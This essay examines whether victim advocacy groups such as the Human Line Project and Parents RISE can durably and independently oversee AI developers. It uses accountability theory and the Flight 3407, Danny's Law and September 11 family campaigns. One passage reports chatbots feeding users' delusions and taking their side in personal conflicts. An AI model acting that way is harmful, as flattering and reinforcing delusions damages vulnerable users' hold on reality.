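# Can victim advocacy groups provide durable, independent oversight of AI developers?

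## What is a victim advocacy group, and what does oversight require?

A victim advocacy group is an organization, founded or led by injured people or their relatives, that tries to change the conduct of those responsible for the injury. Bereaved parents, patients and survivors of abuse have formed such groups for decades. Since 2024, families and users who blame AI systems for deaths, delusions and sexual abuse have done the same. They direct their demands at AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI, which build and release AI models.

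On December 1, 2025, a group of parents projected the words "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto the wall of the National Gallery of Art in Washington to protest lawmakers' attempt to block all state regulation of AI. In February, some of them slept in front of a Los Angeles courthouse to be first in line when the head of Instagram testified in a trial over social media addiction. In March, they returned to Capitol Hill to ask for stronger terms in a House draft of the Kids Online Safety Act. *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, a New York Times story reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, describes these events. Many of the parents in the story blame social media for a child's death. About two years earlier, Megan Garcia, who blames a Character.AI chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell, had told a group of them her story on a video call, and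 they decided that AI was their issue too.

All this makes the parents visible, but oversight also requires the continuing ability to learn what an organization does, question it, judge it and impose consequences on it. Regulators and auditors have this ability by law, while bereaved families have very little of it by right. Whether families can provide durable oversight depends on how much of this ability they can acquire and how long they can keep it.

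### Who decides, and who pays

Several kinds of organization speak on behalf of people whom AI has hurt, and they look similar at first. A useful way to sort them is by who can set their aims, drop a campaign or turn down a donation.

In a victim-led group, the people who suffered the harm or their families make those decisions. The Human Line Project, a Canadian group for people coming out of chatbot-fed delusions and for their relatives, is a clear example. Futurism's *Reality Check* describes it as a grassroots organization founded by Etienne Brisson. According to Michigan Public (2026), it started with a handful of people chatting on Reddit and had around 200 members by January 2026. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts the number at about 400 and describes the project as self-funded, with a first employee whom Brisson hired from among the group's moderators.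 Parents RISE is also victim-led, although it grew out of harms linked to social media, an older technology. Julianna Arnold, whose 17-year-old daughter died after meeting a man on Instagram who gave her fentanyl, founded it in early 2025 with nine other families.

A professional charity has paid staff who speak for a group of people, most of whom never joined the charity. Common Sense Media is the largest example in this field. It has rated films, games and apps for parents since 2003, and it also lobbies for child-safety laws. It has about 140 employees, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025).

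Plaintiffs' law organizations are closer to the victims, because their clients are victims, but lawyers run these organizations. Tech Justice Law, also called Tech Justice Law Project, represents Garcia. The lawyer Meetali Jain founded it in 2023, and its *Meet Our Team* page lists six outside advisers, five of whom practise or teach law. Clients can accept or refuse a settlement, but the lawyers choose which cases to take, and a company's conduct can continue after a case ends.

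At the far end of the scale are industry-funded coalitions that use the language of families. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition sounds like a parents' group, but OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign-finance form the company signed in California that January, lists it as "sponsored by OpenAI". Although that filing was public, Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* later relayed a finding by the San Francisco Standard that several people involved in the coalition had not known where its money came from.

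These organizations often work together. In June 2026 Fairplay, another professional charity, published and endorsed a statement by the bereaved parents of ParentsSOS (*KIDS Act Statement*, 2026). Such alliances can give a small group reach it could not afford. They do not make the charity victim-led, which matters because the two kinds of group tend to take up different injuries. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found that affected individuals usually acted after a tangible personal loss, through complaints and lawsuits. Public-interest groups also took on harms that were spread out, systemic or hard to link to any one person. A victim advocacy group starts from a personal loss, and may or may not come to speak for people whose injuries differ from those of its founders.

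### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An observer can check whether a relationship meets this definition, which is narrower than the common use of the word for almost any virtue in an institution, from openness to efficiency.

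Each part of this definition rules out something that commonly passes for accountability. A company that publishes a safety report when it likes, for no particular audience, has supplied information but has not given an account, because it had no obligation to report and no specific body can question it. Such openness helps a forum but cannot replace one. Bovens also requires that the actor face a possible penalty, whereas some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. A forum that never imposes a penalty can still hold an actor to account, provided the actor knows that it could.

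Two features of the model favor victim groups: consequences can be informal, including the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and recommend changes but usually cannot enforce anything, so they rely on a parliament to press the minister. A group of parents could work the same way, relying on a court or legislature for enforcement. Something like this happened at a Senate hearing in 2024, when more than a dozen parents held up photographs of their dead children and Mark Zuckerberg, under pressure, stood, faced them and apologized. In Bovens's terms, that was a real, if small, consequence. Arnold, who was in the room, thought things might change. The Kids Online Safety Act then passed the Senate by a wide margin but failed in the House.

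Bovens doubted that interest groups and charities amount to full forums. They often lack any means to judge or to sanction, and many are not clearly bounded, authoritative bodies to which an actor could report. Agencies that account to them mostly do so voluntarily. He left the matter as an empirical question about public agencies. The doubt is stronger for a private company, which has no minister above it to whom a group could appeal.

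Pi and colleagues apply the model to AI with this weakness in mind. They treat the people who challenge an AI system as the forum and those who build, deploy or govern it as the actor. They call the challenge "accountability-seeking", which fits because the actor may accept the demand, resist it or go around it. Across the 43 cases, they saw institutions deny responsibility, play down the harm, restrict the means of complaint, defend the algorithm, avoid scrutiny, and offer concessions or delay. A victim group therefore starts as a would-be forum and becomes a real one to the extent that a developer can no longer ignore its questions.

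### Four tasks

Bovens describes a relationship that already exists. A group that has to build one must detect harm, obtain information, judge conduct and bring about consequences.

Before anything in the definition can happen, somebody has to notice that people are getting hurt and connect the injuries to the product. A family with a new kind of injury has no routine for this, unlike an audit office, which receives officials' reports every year and knows roughly what to ask. The chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who counts this work as part of accountability and describes it as "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". The Human Line Project has started to do it. Brooks, the moderator whom Brisson hired, distinguishes delusions about mathematics and science from spiritual ones, and both from persecutory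 ones, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict. These field observations are useful, but they cannot show how common any of these delusions is, or how many would have arisen without a chatbot.

Obtaining information means getting the company to disclose what only it knows. In Senate testimony posted by Tech Justice Law Project, Garcia said she had not been able to see her son's last words because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. If a mother cannot get the record of her child's conversations, a volunteer group is unlikely to see internal test results or staff warnings without a court order, a statute or a leak.

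To judge a developer's conduct, a victim group needs a standard as well as a grievance. It has to be able to say what a competent and careful developer would have done, in terms that a judge or an engineer would recognize. It also has to be able to reach a favorable verdict, because a company that expects condemnation whatever it does has little reason to listen. Bovens points out that forums often approve of what they examine. He also describes "the problem of many hands", which is that outsiders can rarely work out who in a large organization contributed what to a bad result. Courts often get around this by holding the organization answerable as a whole. Victim groups will mostly have to do the same, since they cannot see which team at a developer approved which feature.

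A victim advocacy group needs other people most when it tries to impose consequences on a developer. Lawsuits, fines, new statutes, lost customers and bad publicity all count, no matter who delivers them. The group must be able to trigger such consequences more than once, and the developer must expect that it can.

Winning a law is different from overseeing a developer. Accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at conduct, while consultation and lobbying feed into future decisions. A group that persuades a legislature to require age checks on chatbots has influenced policy, but it oversees the developer only if it can later find out whether the checks work and bring consequences for the company if they don't. Bovens concedes that the line is thin in practice, since actors who expect to answer for their conduct adjust it beforehand. A statute can also create the reporting duty that a forum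 needs, which makes the law a tool of oversight worth fighting for, but someone still has to use it. Pi and colleagues found that success in their cases was often partial, reversible or limited in scope, and they advise campaigners to treat implementing a promised change as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. Advocates have many laws to monitor, since 38 states enacted 100 AI-related laws in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

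### Durability and independence

A victim group could perform all four tasks for a few months and then dissolve, or perform them for decades while funded by the developer. Oversight therefore also requires durability and independence, which together with the four tasks make six tests of whether a victim group can oversee an AI developer.

Durability is the ability to keep watching developers after the founders tire, news coverage fades and the first law is passed. The simplest sign is how many years a group has been active, and by that measure groups led by AI victims are still new. Parents RISE is less than two years old, while Common Sense Media has lasted more than twenty years. But an organization can survive while its attention shifts elsewhere, so better signs are whether it still questions the same companies after its first victory and whether anyone other than a founder has ever run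 it.

A group is independent if it can criticize the company it oversees without losing money, access or a legal position that it needs. Capture is the gradual loss of that independence, as the overseer shifts toward serving the company. Money is the most obvious cause, but regular meetings with executives, a shared outlook or a legal settlement can have the same effect. Google and Character.AI settled with Garcia and other parents on undisclosed terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the terms restrict what any of the families may now say or do. This definition covers only independence from the overseen company. A group that lives on foundation grants may be wholly independent of OpenAI and still have to please a foundation.

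The share of income that comes from the overseen industry is the most natural measure, but it is hard to establish. Common Sense Media told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI was one of 21 business partners who together contributed about $10 million in 2024, just under a third of revenue. It declined to say how much came from OpenAI. The tax filing in ProPublica's *Common Sense Media* shows revenue of $38.0 million for that year, which would make $10 million closer to a quarter. The filing reports that 65.0 percent of income came from contributions and 33.9 percent from program services, but it does not name the payers. The partners include cable and streaming companies that license Common Sense Media's reviews, so the $10 million overstates the role of AI developers. But it may also leave out some of the developers' money, since they can give as donors. Common Sense Media's Youth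 AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products for children, lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders.

The institute acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, and says that it keeps complete editorial control. Common Sense Media's *Partner with us* likewise says that funding never influences its policy positions. Such statements may well be true, but a captured group would make them too. Acting against a funder's interests is better evidence of independence. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that in 2025, while Common Sense Media was partnered with OpenAI, it co-sponsored a California bill on children's chatbots that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed. That counts in its favor, although three months after the governor vetoed the bill, the two organizations were backing a ballot measure together. The Human Line Project has no such ties, but at last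 report it had one employee.

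## Why might victims make good watchdogs?

### Why a few firms out-organize a large public

Victim-led groups are usually small and short of money, while the companies they want to watch are among the richest in the world. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such an imbalance is normal, even when the public would gain more from a rule than the companies would lose.

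Suppose a safety rule would save two million users $20 each and cost four firms $5 million each. The users would gain $40 million in total and the firms would lose only $20 million, but each firm has more reason to organize. Each user has only $20 at stake, can hardly change the result by joining a campaign, and will benefit from the rule anyway if other people fight for it. A rational user therefore does not join. A firm with $5 million at stake can afford its own lobbyist, and it will notice if one of the other three stops paying its share of a joint campaign. Olson called a large group like the users "latent" because it could be powerful but will not act unless someone coerces its members or rewards them individually for joining. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay for the whole effort alone.

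Olson pointed to the lobbies of his day as evidence. Business accounted for 825 of the 1,247 organizations in a congressional index from the late 1940s, and 153 of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers were among the "forgotten groups" with no comparable lobby. Olson thought business had the advantage on matters of special importance to one industry, but not on broad national questions, where the business community is itself a large group that has trouble organizing. A rule about how chatbots talk to children is of special importance to AI developers in this sense.

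Laws that burden one industry for everyone's benefit do pass, however, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation. Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 book Wilson edited, describes how he sent students to study government agencies and test economic theories he thought misguided, chiefly the theory that industries capture their regulators. In the book's last chapter, he sorted policies by whether few or many people benefit and whether few or many bear the costs. Rules on car safety and clean air are hard to pass because many people share the benefits while a few bear the costs. Wilson argued that such laws need an entrepreneur, someone who uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive, and who represents people who never organized. One of his examples was Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who campaigned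 for safer cars in the 1960s.

### What injury and grief change

A bereaved parent can play this role because she cares far more about the outcome than the average user does. Olson acknowledged that a group whose members have very unequal stakes is more likely to act than another group of the same size, because the members who care most may do the work alone. Parents RISE could start with ten families, without recruiting every parent who worries about social media.

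But Olson's theory fits victims less well than this suggests. It assumes that people act because they expect to benefit. A law on chatbots cannot bring back Megan Garcia's son, and it would mainly protect other people's children. Bereaved parents presumably keep going more out of duty or anger than for expected gain. Olson admitted that his theory shed little light on charities that help others or on people who work for lost causes, and he thought psychology might explain irrational devotion better than economics.

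People with this kind of motive are hard to buy off, which is valuable in a watchdog. But the motive is also hard to predict, and Olson's theory gives no way to tell whether it will last two years or twenty. A few families also bear the burden of providing a benefit that millions share. Olson found the same pattern in small groups, where the members with the most at stake do more than their share, and he expected their effort to fall short of what would be best for the whole group.

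Grief can also move people outside the group. In *Billionaire Backlash*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals can give a scattered public something to rally around (Niskanen Center interview, *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*). In one of their cases, retold in a Prospect review, the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, seemed all but dead until Edward Snowden leaked details of government surveillance. After the leak, only ten members of the European Parliament voted against it.

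The reviewer adds that outrage holds back the lobbyists' allies "at least temporarily". *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) presents a model with a similar limit, in which an agency may serve unorganized groups, but only while the issue still affects how people vote.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

Even a determined group needs someone with the power to act on what it finds. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) explains how legislators can use other people's complaints. It responds to the charge that the US Congress neglects its duty to supervise government agencies.

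They argued that a legislature can supervise agencies in two ways. In police-patrol oversight, it looks for trouble itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give examples: legislators and their staff read documents, commission scientific studies, observe agencies in the field and hold hearings. This is expensive, and legislators can examine only a sample of what agencies do. In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch agencies, such as access to information and a right to complain, and steps in when someone objects. Legislators then spend their time on problems that voters care about, and they get the credit for fixing them. Congress may therefore hold few hearings because it relies on fire-alarm oversight.

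Victims are well placed to raise an alarm. A family that goes through a dead child's phone may learn of a dangerous product before any official does. An alarm about a private company works less directly, because the family alerts a legislator or regulator, who then has to act against the company.

But an alarm works poorly when nobody connects an injury to the product, and it usually comes after someone has been hurt, whereas a patrol can find a bad practice before it injures anyone. The people who raise alarms are also not neutral. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, accepts that the prospect of complaints deters some misconduct by agencies, but points out that complainants are by definition groups whom the agency's decisions affect. Companies can complain to legislators too, and if Olson was right about who organizes, they will do so more often than victims.

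An alarm does not guarantee a response, either. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene than about the procedures legislatures use to control agencies. The bereaved parents at the 2024 Senate hearing sounded about as loud an alarm as private citizens can, and the Kids Online Safety Act still failed.

### A third party at the table

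In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving outside groups a much larger role than raising the alarm. They started from the problem of inspectors who deal with the same firm for years. Such an inspector can learn to trust the firm, overlook trivial breaches and get better results than strict enforcement of the rules would, but long acquaintance also makes it easier for bribes and cozy understandings to develop. An agency can reduce that risk by rotating its inspectors or taking away their discretion, but it then loses the benefits of cooperation.

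Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an example from the political scientist John Scholz. A factory chooses whether to cooperate with a pollution rule or evade it, and an agency chooses whether to enforce the rule flexibly or strictly. Each cell of the table shows how much sulfur the factory removes in a year and what the rule costs the factory.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory cooperates** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
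| **Factory evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the factory and the agency deal with each other only once, the factory saves money by evading the rules and the agency removes more sulfur by enforcing them strictly, regardless of what the other does. The result is 75 tons of sulfur removed and $3 million in costs for the factory, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. They can reach that better result if they deal with each other repeatedly and the agency plays tit for tat, staying flexible while the factory cooperates and turning strict when it cheats.

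Capture can wreck this arrangement. Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured agency as one that gives some weight, between 0 and 1, to the firm's welfare and the rest to its own aims. A little sympathy can help, because it stops the agency from treating cooperative firms harshly. With too much, the agency would rather tolerate cheating than punish it. If both sides' payoffs are measured on the same scale, the agency stops punishing once the weight exceeds (P − S)/(T − S), where T is the payoff from cheating a cooperative opponent, P is the payoff when both sides are hostile, and S is the payoff to the side that cooperates and gets cheated. With illustrative payoffs of T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, the threshold is one-third.

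Ayres and Braithwaite propose a remedy called tripartism, which makes a public interest group the third party in regulation, alongside the regulator and the firm. The group receives all the information that the regulator has, so it can judge whether the firm is cheating. It joins the negotiations, so the other two cannot make a deal without its knowledge. It also has the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator, so it can punish the firm when the regulator will not. Ayres and Braithwaite want whichever group can best contest the public interest in a given field, even if it has a stake in the outcome. They include trade unions, whose members stand to gain directly from safer workplaces. By that standard, a group of injured users or bereaved parents could qualify.

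An example with invented figures shows how this might change a firm's behavior. Suppose a lax deal with the regulator gains the firm $10 million, and exposure would cost it $50 million in penalties and lost business. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the firm's expected profit from the deal is $5 million. At 20 percent, it is zero. Above 20 percent the firm does better to obey the law, so a group can deter bad deals even if it would miss most of them.

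The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of exposure. If the group could only embarrass the firm, and embarrassment cost $15 million, the chance of exposure would have to exceed two-thirds to make the deal unprofitable. Adding groups raises that chance. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the deal, the combined chance would be 19 percent with two groups and 27 percent with three. Three groups would therefore be enough to make the deal unprofitable at the original penalty.

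Ayres and Braithwaite also emphasize that a firm trying to protect a lax deal has to win over the agency and every group that can sue, because any one of them can upset it. Each additional group raises the cost of capture without making the deal worth more. If even one group refuses every offer, the firm has wasted what it spent on the rest. They give Nader as an example of someone no sensible company would try to bribe, and a parent who has lost a child to a product may be another. *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, a later economic model, also assumes that money does not sway activists. It finds that they can leave society better off by disciplining a captured regulator, even when they know less than regulators and their campaigns waste resources.

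### Who guards the guardian?

A firm can try to capture a group just as it captures an agency, and some groups have ended up serving other interests. Appointing a second watchdog to oversee the first doesn't solve this, because someone must then oversee the second. Ayres and Braithwaite instead want the role of guardian to stay open to challengers. They take the idea from the economics of contestable markets, in which even a lone seller keeps prices low for fear of attracting a rival. Groups would compete for the third seat, candidates within each group would compete to fill it, and all members could see what their representative had agreed to. They think this can work without constant challenges, as long as a few attentive members can protest and occasionally vote a representative out.

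Ayres and Braithwaite would have the state deny oversight powers to groups that lack democratic rules, which could exclude some victim groups. A founder often leads because of what she suffered, without being elected, and a group whose founder answers to nobody would not meet the condition. A rival may know more than she does about the product, but will find it hard to accuse a grieving mother of being too lenient with the company. Confidential settlements make such a challenge harder, because other members cannot see what a founder has promised. New families can form their own groups, but only if they have the time and money.

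Ayres and Braithwaite worried more about zealotry than capture. Tit for tat requires forgiveness, and a group that thrives on conflict may punish firms that are cooperating. Its supporters may prefer a glorious defeat to a dull compromise. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement across 34 states was less effective where labor was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that labor was the cause, because Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints, and poor enforcement may produce complaints.

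They reply that advocacy groups become more zealous when they are excluded from regulation. A group that cannot tell whether a firm is cheating does best to attack every time, since in Scholz's example strictness is the better choice whether or not the firm is cheating. Once the group has the regulator's information and expects to deal with the firm again, it can go easy on firms that behave. If it sues without good evidence, it still has to persuade a judge.

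This reply is plausible for a trade union that bargains every year. It is less convincing for victims, because a bereaved parent who is hard to buy off can be hard to satisfy for the same reason. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that some activists hold to a principle even when doing so sets back their own cause. Such activists would struggle to give a developer the occasional favorable verdict that keeps it listening.

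In the field studies that Ayres and Braithwaite reviewed, the main problem where workers had a formal role in safety was weakness, disorganization or apathy. On one joint safety committee, a superintendent announced his decisions and gave no reasons. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted the state to pay for lawyers and technical advisers, and they warned that tripartism fails where the weaker side has neither power nor information.

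They also saw the value of people who live with a product every day. Nursing home residents can tell whether the home is keeping its promise to serve hot food, while an inspector returns only once a year. Current chatbot users have some of this knowledge, but a bereaved parent may know one past case in painful detail and have no way to tell how the product behaves today.

Ayres and Braithwaite called their case theoretical and hoped only that outside groups might become "credible watchdogs". They designed tripartism to enforce existing laws alongside a regulator that already carries out inspections. A victim group with the right to see everything the regulator has would learn little if the regulator had never inspected an AI developer. Where no agency does so, the group has no negotiations to join and must first get a law passed that would create them.

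## How have victim groups changed safety laws and standards?

Bereaved families have won safety laws, even against industries with far more money and lobbyists. The families of those killed on Continental Flight 3407, which crashed in 2009, won a law within eighteen months of the crash. The parents of Danny Keysar, a toddler who died in a defective portable crib, waited ten years for one. Relatives of people who died on September 11, 2001, won a national commission and then a law. What these groups did next matters more for oversight. The Flight 3407 families still watch the aviation regulator, Danny's parents built a lasting organization, and the September 11 group closed down soon after its law passed.

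### Flight 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air plane flying as Continental Connection Flight 3407 lost speed as it approached Buffalo, New York, and the pilots did not notice. When a device shook the control column to warn them, they reacted wrongly, and the plane stalled and crashed into a house. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and a man in the house. According to MPR News' *Congress OKs Oberstar-sponsored overhaul of airline pilot rules* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, faulted the pilots' actions and the way Colgan hired and trained its crews.

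A public investigator worked out what had gone wrong for the families, and its findings pointed to something Congress could regulate. Megan Garcia had no such help in her case against Character.AI.

The Families of Continental Flight 3407 also made specific demands. Their *Gameplan for Aviation Safety Improvements* called for a minimum of 1,500 flight hours, a central database of pilots' records and better management of fatigue. Many regional airlines had been hiring pilots with as few as 250 hours, according to *How the 1500 Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (2026), an article by ALPA, a pilots' union that supports the rule. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2009), a victim's father testified alongside the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the presidents of two airline trade associations. The House passed a first bill by 409 to 11 that October, the Senate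 approved the final version without debate, and President Obama signed it on August 1, 2010.

Congress set the hours requirement itself rather than leaving it to the FAA. The law required every airline pilot, including first officers, to hold an airline transport pilot certificate by August 2013, and set the minimum for that certificate at 1,500 flight hours. The certificate requirement would take effect even if the FAA never wrote a regulation. The agency could reduce the hours only for pilots who had taken academic courses that it judged would improve safety more than the missing flight hours would.

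After the law passed, Scott Maurer, whose daughter Lorin died in the crash, said in the Families of Continental Flight 3407's *Focus on FAA Implementation of Safety Legislation* that the families were tracking 41 tasks it had given the FAA. In October 2010 the group criticized a proposal by the Regional Airline Association, made through an FAA advisory committee, to require 500 hours instead of 1,500. Another fight was over limits on pilots' working hours, which the FAA estimated would cost $1.25 billion over ten years, while a consultant's study cited by the industry estimated $19.64 billion. In PBS's *Flight 3407 Families Take On the Airline Lobby*, Kevin Kuwik, Lorin Maurer's boyfriend, said the airlines were "just trying to outlast everybody."

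Attempts to weaken the flight-hour rule for airline pilots have so far failed. AviationPros' *After 50 Died in Clarence, Flight 3407 Families Made Flying Safer* (2022) reports that Republic Airways asked in 2022 to hire graduates of its own academy with 750 hours. SkyWest wanted to turn some scheduled flights into charters so that it could use co-pilots with as few as 190 hours. The FAA refused Republic's request. The next year, a House bill to renew the FAA's funding and powers would have let pilots earn a tenth of the required hours in an advanced simulator. Nick Langworthy, a congressman from western New York, worked with the families on an amendment to remove that provision. It passed by 243 votes to 191, although the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the committee that wrote the bill both opposed it. Eno Center for Transportation's *House Gives Overwhelming, Bipartisan Support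 to FAA Bill* describes the families as "an unusually cohesive and persistent lobbying force". The final 2024 law kept the flight-hour rule.

In July 2025 Bryan Bedford, who had run Republic when it sought the exemption, became head of the FAA. He had once called the rule "arbitrary", according to Spectrum News' *Trump's FAA pick grilled over views of Flight 3407-inspired pilot training rules* (2025). By then the families had met the transportation secretary, who they said assured them that he planned no change. They were still questioning the FAA about the rule sixteen years after the crash, which is strong evidence of durability. The crash happened in one place, which gave western New York's representatives and Senator Charles Schumer, who was majority leader in 2022, a reason to take up the cause. Few victim groups have that advantage, and families who blame chatbots are scattered across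 the country.

### Does the hours rule save lives?

The families of the Flight 3407 victims have defended the 1,500-hour requirement for pilots, the part of their law with the weakest evidence behind it. Both pilots of that flight had more than 1,500 hours, as House committee chairman Sam Graves pointed out in 2023, so the requirement would not have disqualified either of them.

The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) separates the cost of what Congress had ordered from the cost of the training the agency had added itself.

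| | Cost | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline transport certificate for first officers, with 1,500 hours** | $6,374 million | None the FAA could identify |
| **Credit for military and academic training** | Saves $2,309 million | Not estimated separately |
| **Added training course and qualification on the specific aircraft** | $313 million | $577 million |

The FAA also counted 58 accidents between 2001 and 2010, with 99 deaths, that the new standards might have prevented. However, it attributed the benefit to the training, not the flight hours. Graves similarly argued for simulators because pilots can practise handling engine failures and storms in them, whereas most of the 1,500 hours may come from flying a small propeller plane in good weather.

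Supporters of the hours requirement point to the safety record. Crashes of US commercial planes killed 1,186 people in the two decades before Flight 3407, while accidents on US airline flights killed two between the law's passage and the summer of 2022. But the same law changed training, rest periods and the checking of pilots' records, so the effect of the hours requirement can't be isolated from these figures. The safety record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. That crash doesn't settle whether the requirement works either, because the main problem it exposed was a helicopter route that ran too close to planes on approach.

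Neither the pilots' union nor the airlines are neutral, since scarce pilots can get higher pay and airlines want cheaper recruits. Regional airlines raised first-year pay for first officers from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

On this evidence, the added training was probably worth its cost, but the case for the full 1,500 hours is weak. The families' persistence is still understandable, because anyone can check whether a pilot has 1,500 hours or see when a regulator lowers the number. Judging whether a simulator course is a fair substitute takes expertise, and most of the people offering that judgment had money at stake. But a watchdog that resists every change to a rule will sometimes block an improvement. AI developers could reasonably ask whether a victim group would ever let them replace a crude safeguard with a better one.

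### Danny's Law and the agency behind it

On May 12, 1998, a Playskool portable crib strangled 16-month-old Danny Keysar at a licensed childcare home in Chicago. The day after the funeral, his family read in the Chicago Tribune that he was "the 12th child to die", his mother, Linda Ginzel, recalled in KEVN's *Defective federal database consumer product complaints leaves out deaths, injuries* (2023). The manufacturer and the government had known about the defect, but the childcare home had not. Ginzel and her husband, Boaz Keysar, founded Kids in Danger in 1998.

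Their problem, unlike that of the Flight 3407 families, was that officials already had the information but it did not reach the people using the product. Safety standards for most nursery goods were also voluntary. Makers of nursery goods could supply registration cards, as car seat makers already did, so that they could contact buyers about a recall, and the voluntary standards could be made compulsory.

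Danny's Law passed as one section of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, a broad overhaul of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The act passed 424 to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. Danny's Law requires the CPSC to examine the voluntary standards for durable infant products together with consumer groups, manufacturers and independent engineers. The agency must then issue mandatory standards that are substantially the same or stricter.

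This procedure makes writing voluntary standards important, because their contents may later become law. Kids in Danger takes part in the industry committees that write them. Serving on these committees lets advocates question a design before a child dies, which fire-alarm oversight cannot do. But advocates also work alongside manufacturers for years, which creates the same risk of cozy understandings that Ayres and Braithwaite saw in long-serving inspectors.

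The standards still have force. Justia's *Recalls* (2026) lists a high chair and a baby bath seat that sellers recalled in February 2026 for violating them. It is harder to establish how many lives the standards have saved. Public Citizen, a consumer group, notes that crib deaths fell by nearly 80 percent between 1973 and 2019, but 35 of those 46 years came before the law. In 2023, KEVN found that the public database of product complaints still left out deaths and injuries known to manufacturers and the government. Ginzel had discovered much the same failure in 1998.

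Every part of this arrangement relies on the CPSC. In May 2025 President Trump fired three of its five commissioners, all Democrats (Cai, Niedzwiadek and Otterbein, 2025, *Trump fires 3 consumer watchdog commissioners as he dismantles agency*). In its next budget request, the agency proposed moving its work into the health department. The Consumer Federation of America pointed out that this would need an act of Congress. By September 2025 one commissioner remained.

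Trista Hamsmith's 18-month-old daughter, Reese, died in 2020 after swallowing a button battery from a remote control. Hamsmith started a nonprofit and in 2022 helped win Reese's Law, which made such batteries harder for children to reach but did not cover toys. CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* reports that her effort to extend the standard to toys stalled after the CPSC firings. Richard Trumka, one of the fired commissioners, blamed the new leadership for giving in to industry and said a lone commissioner could not pass rules. The CPSC denied that it was hindered and said it measured success by the unsafe products it kept from consumers, not by the number of its regulations. The toy industry's trade association argued that there was no scientific evidence of a flaw in the existing standard.

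Some evidence supports the agency's account of itself. It announced a record 422 recalls in 2025, according to *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026), an opinion piece in Product Safety Letter. But recalls deal with products already on sale, and Hamsmith wanted a rule to stop dangerous ones from reaching shops. The commission regained the power to pass rules on September 8, 2026, when a third member took office. Two weeks later, an appeals court upheld the firings, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). The trial judge closed the case on November 30.

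The ruling means that a president can replace the people who enforce a victim group's law. The Flight 3407 families were less exposed to this because Congress wrote their number into the statute. Danny's parents obtained a more flexible law that requires an agency to keep setting and improving standards, but its effect depends on how well the agency does this. Advocates for an AI law face the same choice between a fixed rule that may prove mistaken and a flexible one that a new administration can neglect.

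### The September 11 families

The Family Steering Committee, whose twelve members had all lost relatives in the September 11 attacks, first sought an investigation and later new rules. The group took its name in 2002, when a yearlong effort by families ended with the creation of the 9/11 Commission, which the White House had at first opposed. The Family Steering Committee (2005) stated that it received no financial or other support from any organization or individual.

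The Family Steering Committee then monitored the 9/11 Commission, which it had helped to create. Members gave the commission their own research and lists of questions, and received updates on its progress. The committee's *FSC Report Card for the 9/11 Commission* (September 2003) acknowledged that members knew only what they had learned from open hearings and from talking to commissioners and the staff director. That month they also protested that government minders were still sitting in on the commission's interviews. In July 2004 they said they had hoped the hearings would address more of their questions, and a few days later they warmly thanked the commissioners for the final report.

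In Bovens's terms, the committee was close to a working forum. It could question the commission, judge it favorably or unfavorably, and embarrass it in the press. But it could not make anyone testify and relied on the commission to do so.

The families next pressed Congress to adopt the commission's recommendations. They publicly blamed a faction of House Republicans for holding up the bill and wrote an open letter asking President Bush to intervene. In December 2004, he signed a law carrying out many of the recommendations. The families' committee issued its final statement in January 2005 and stopped updating its website in February.

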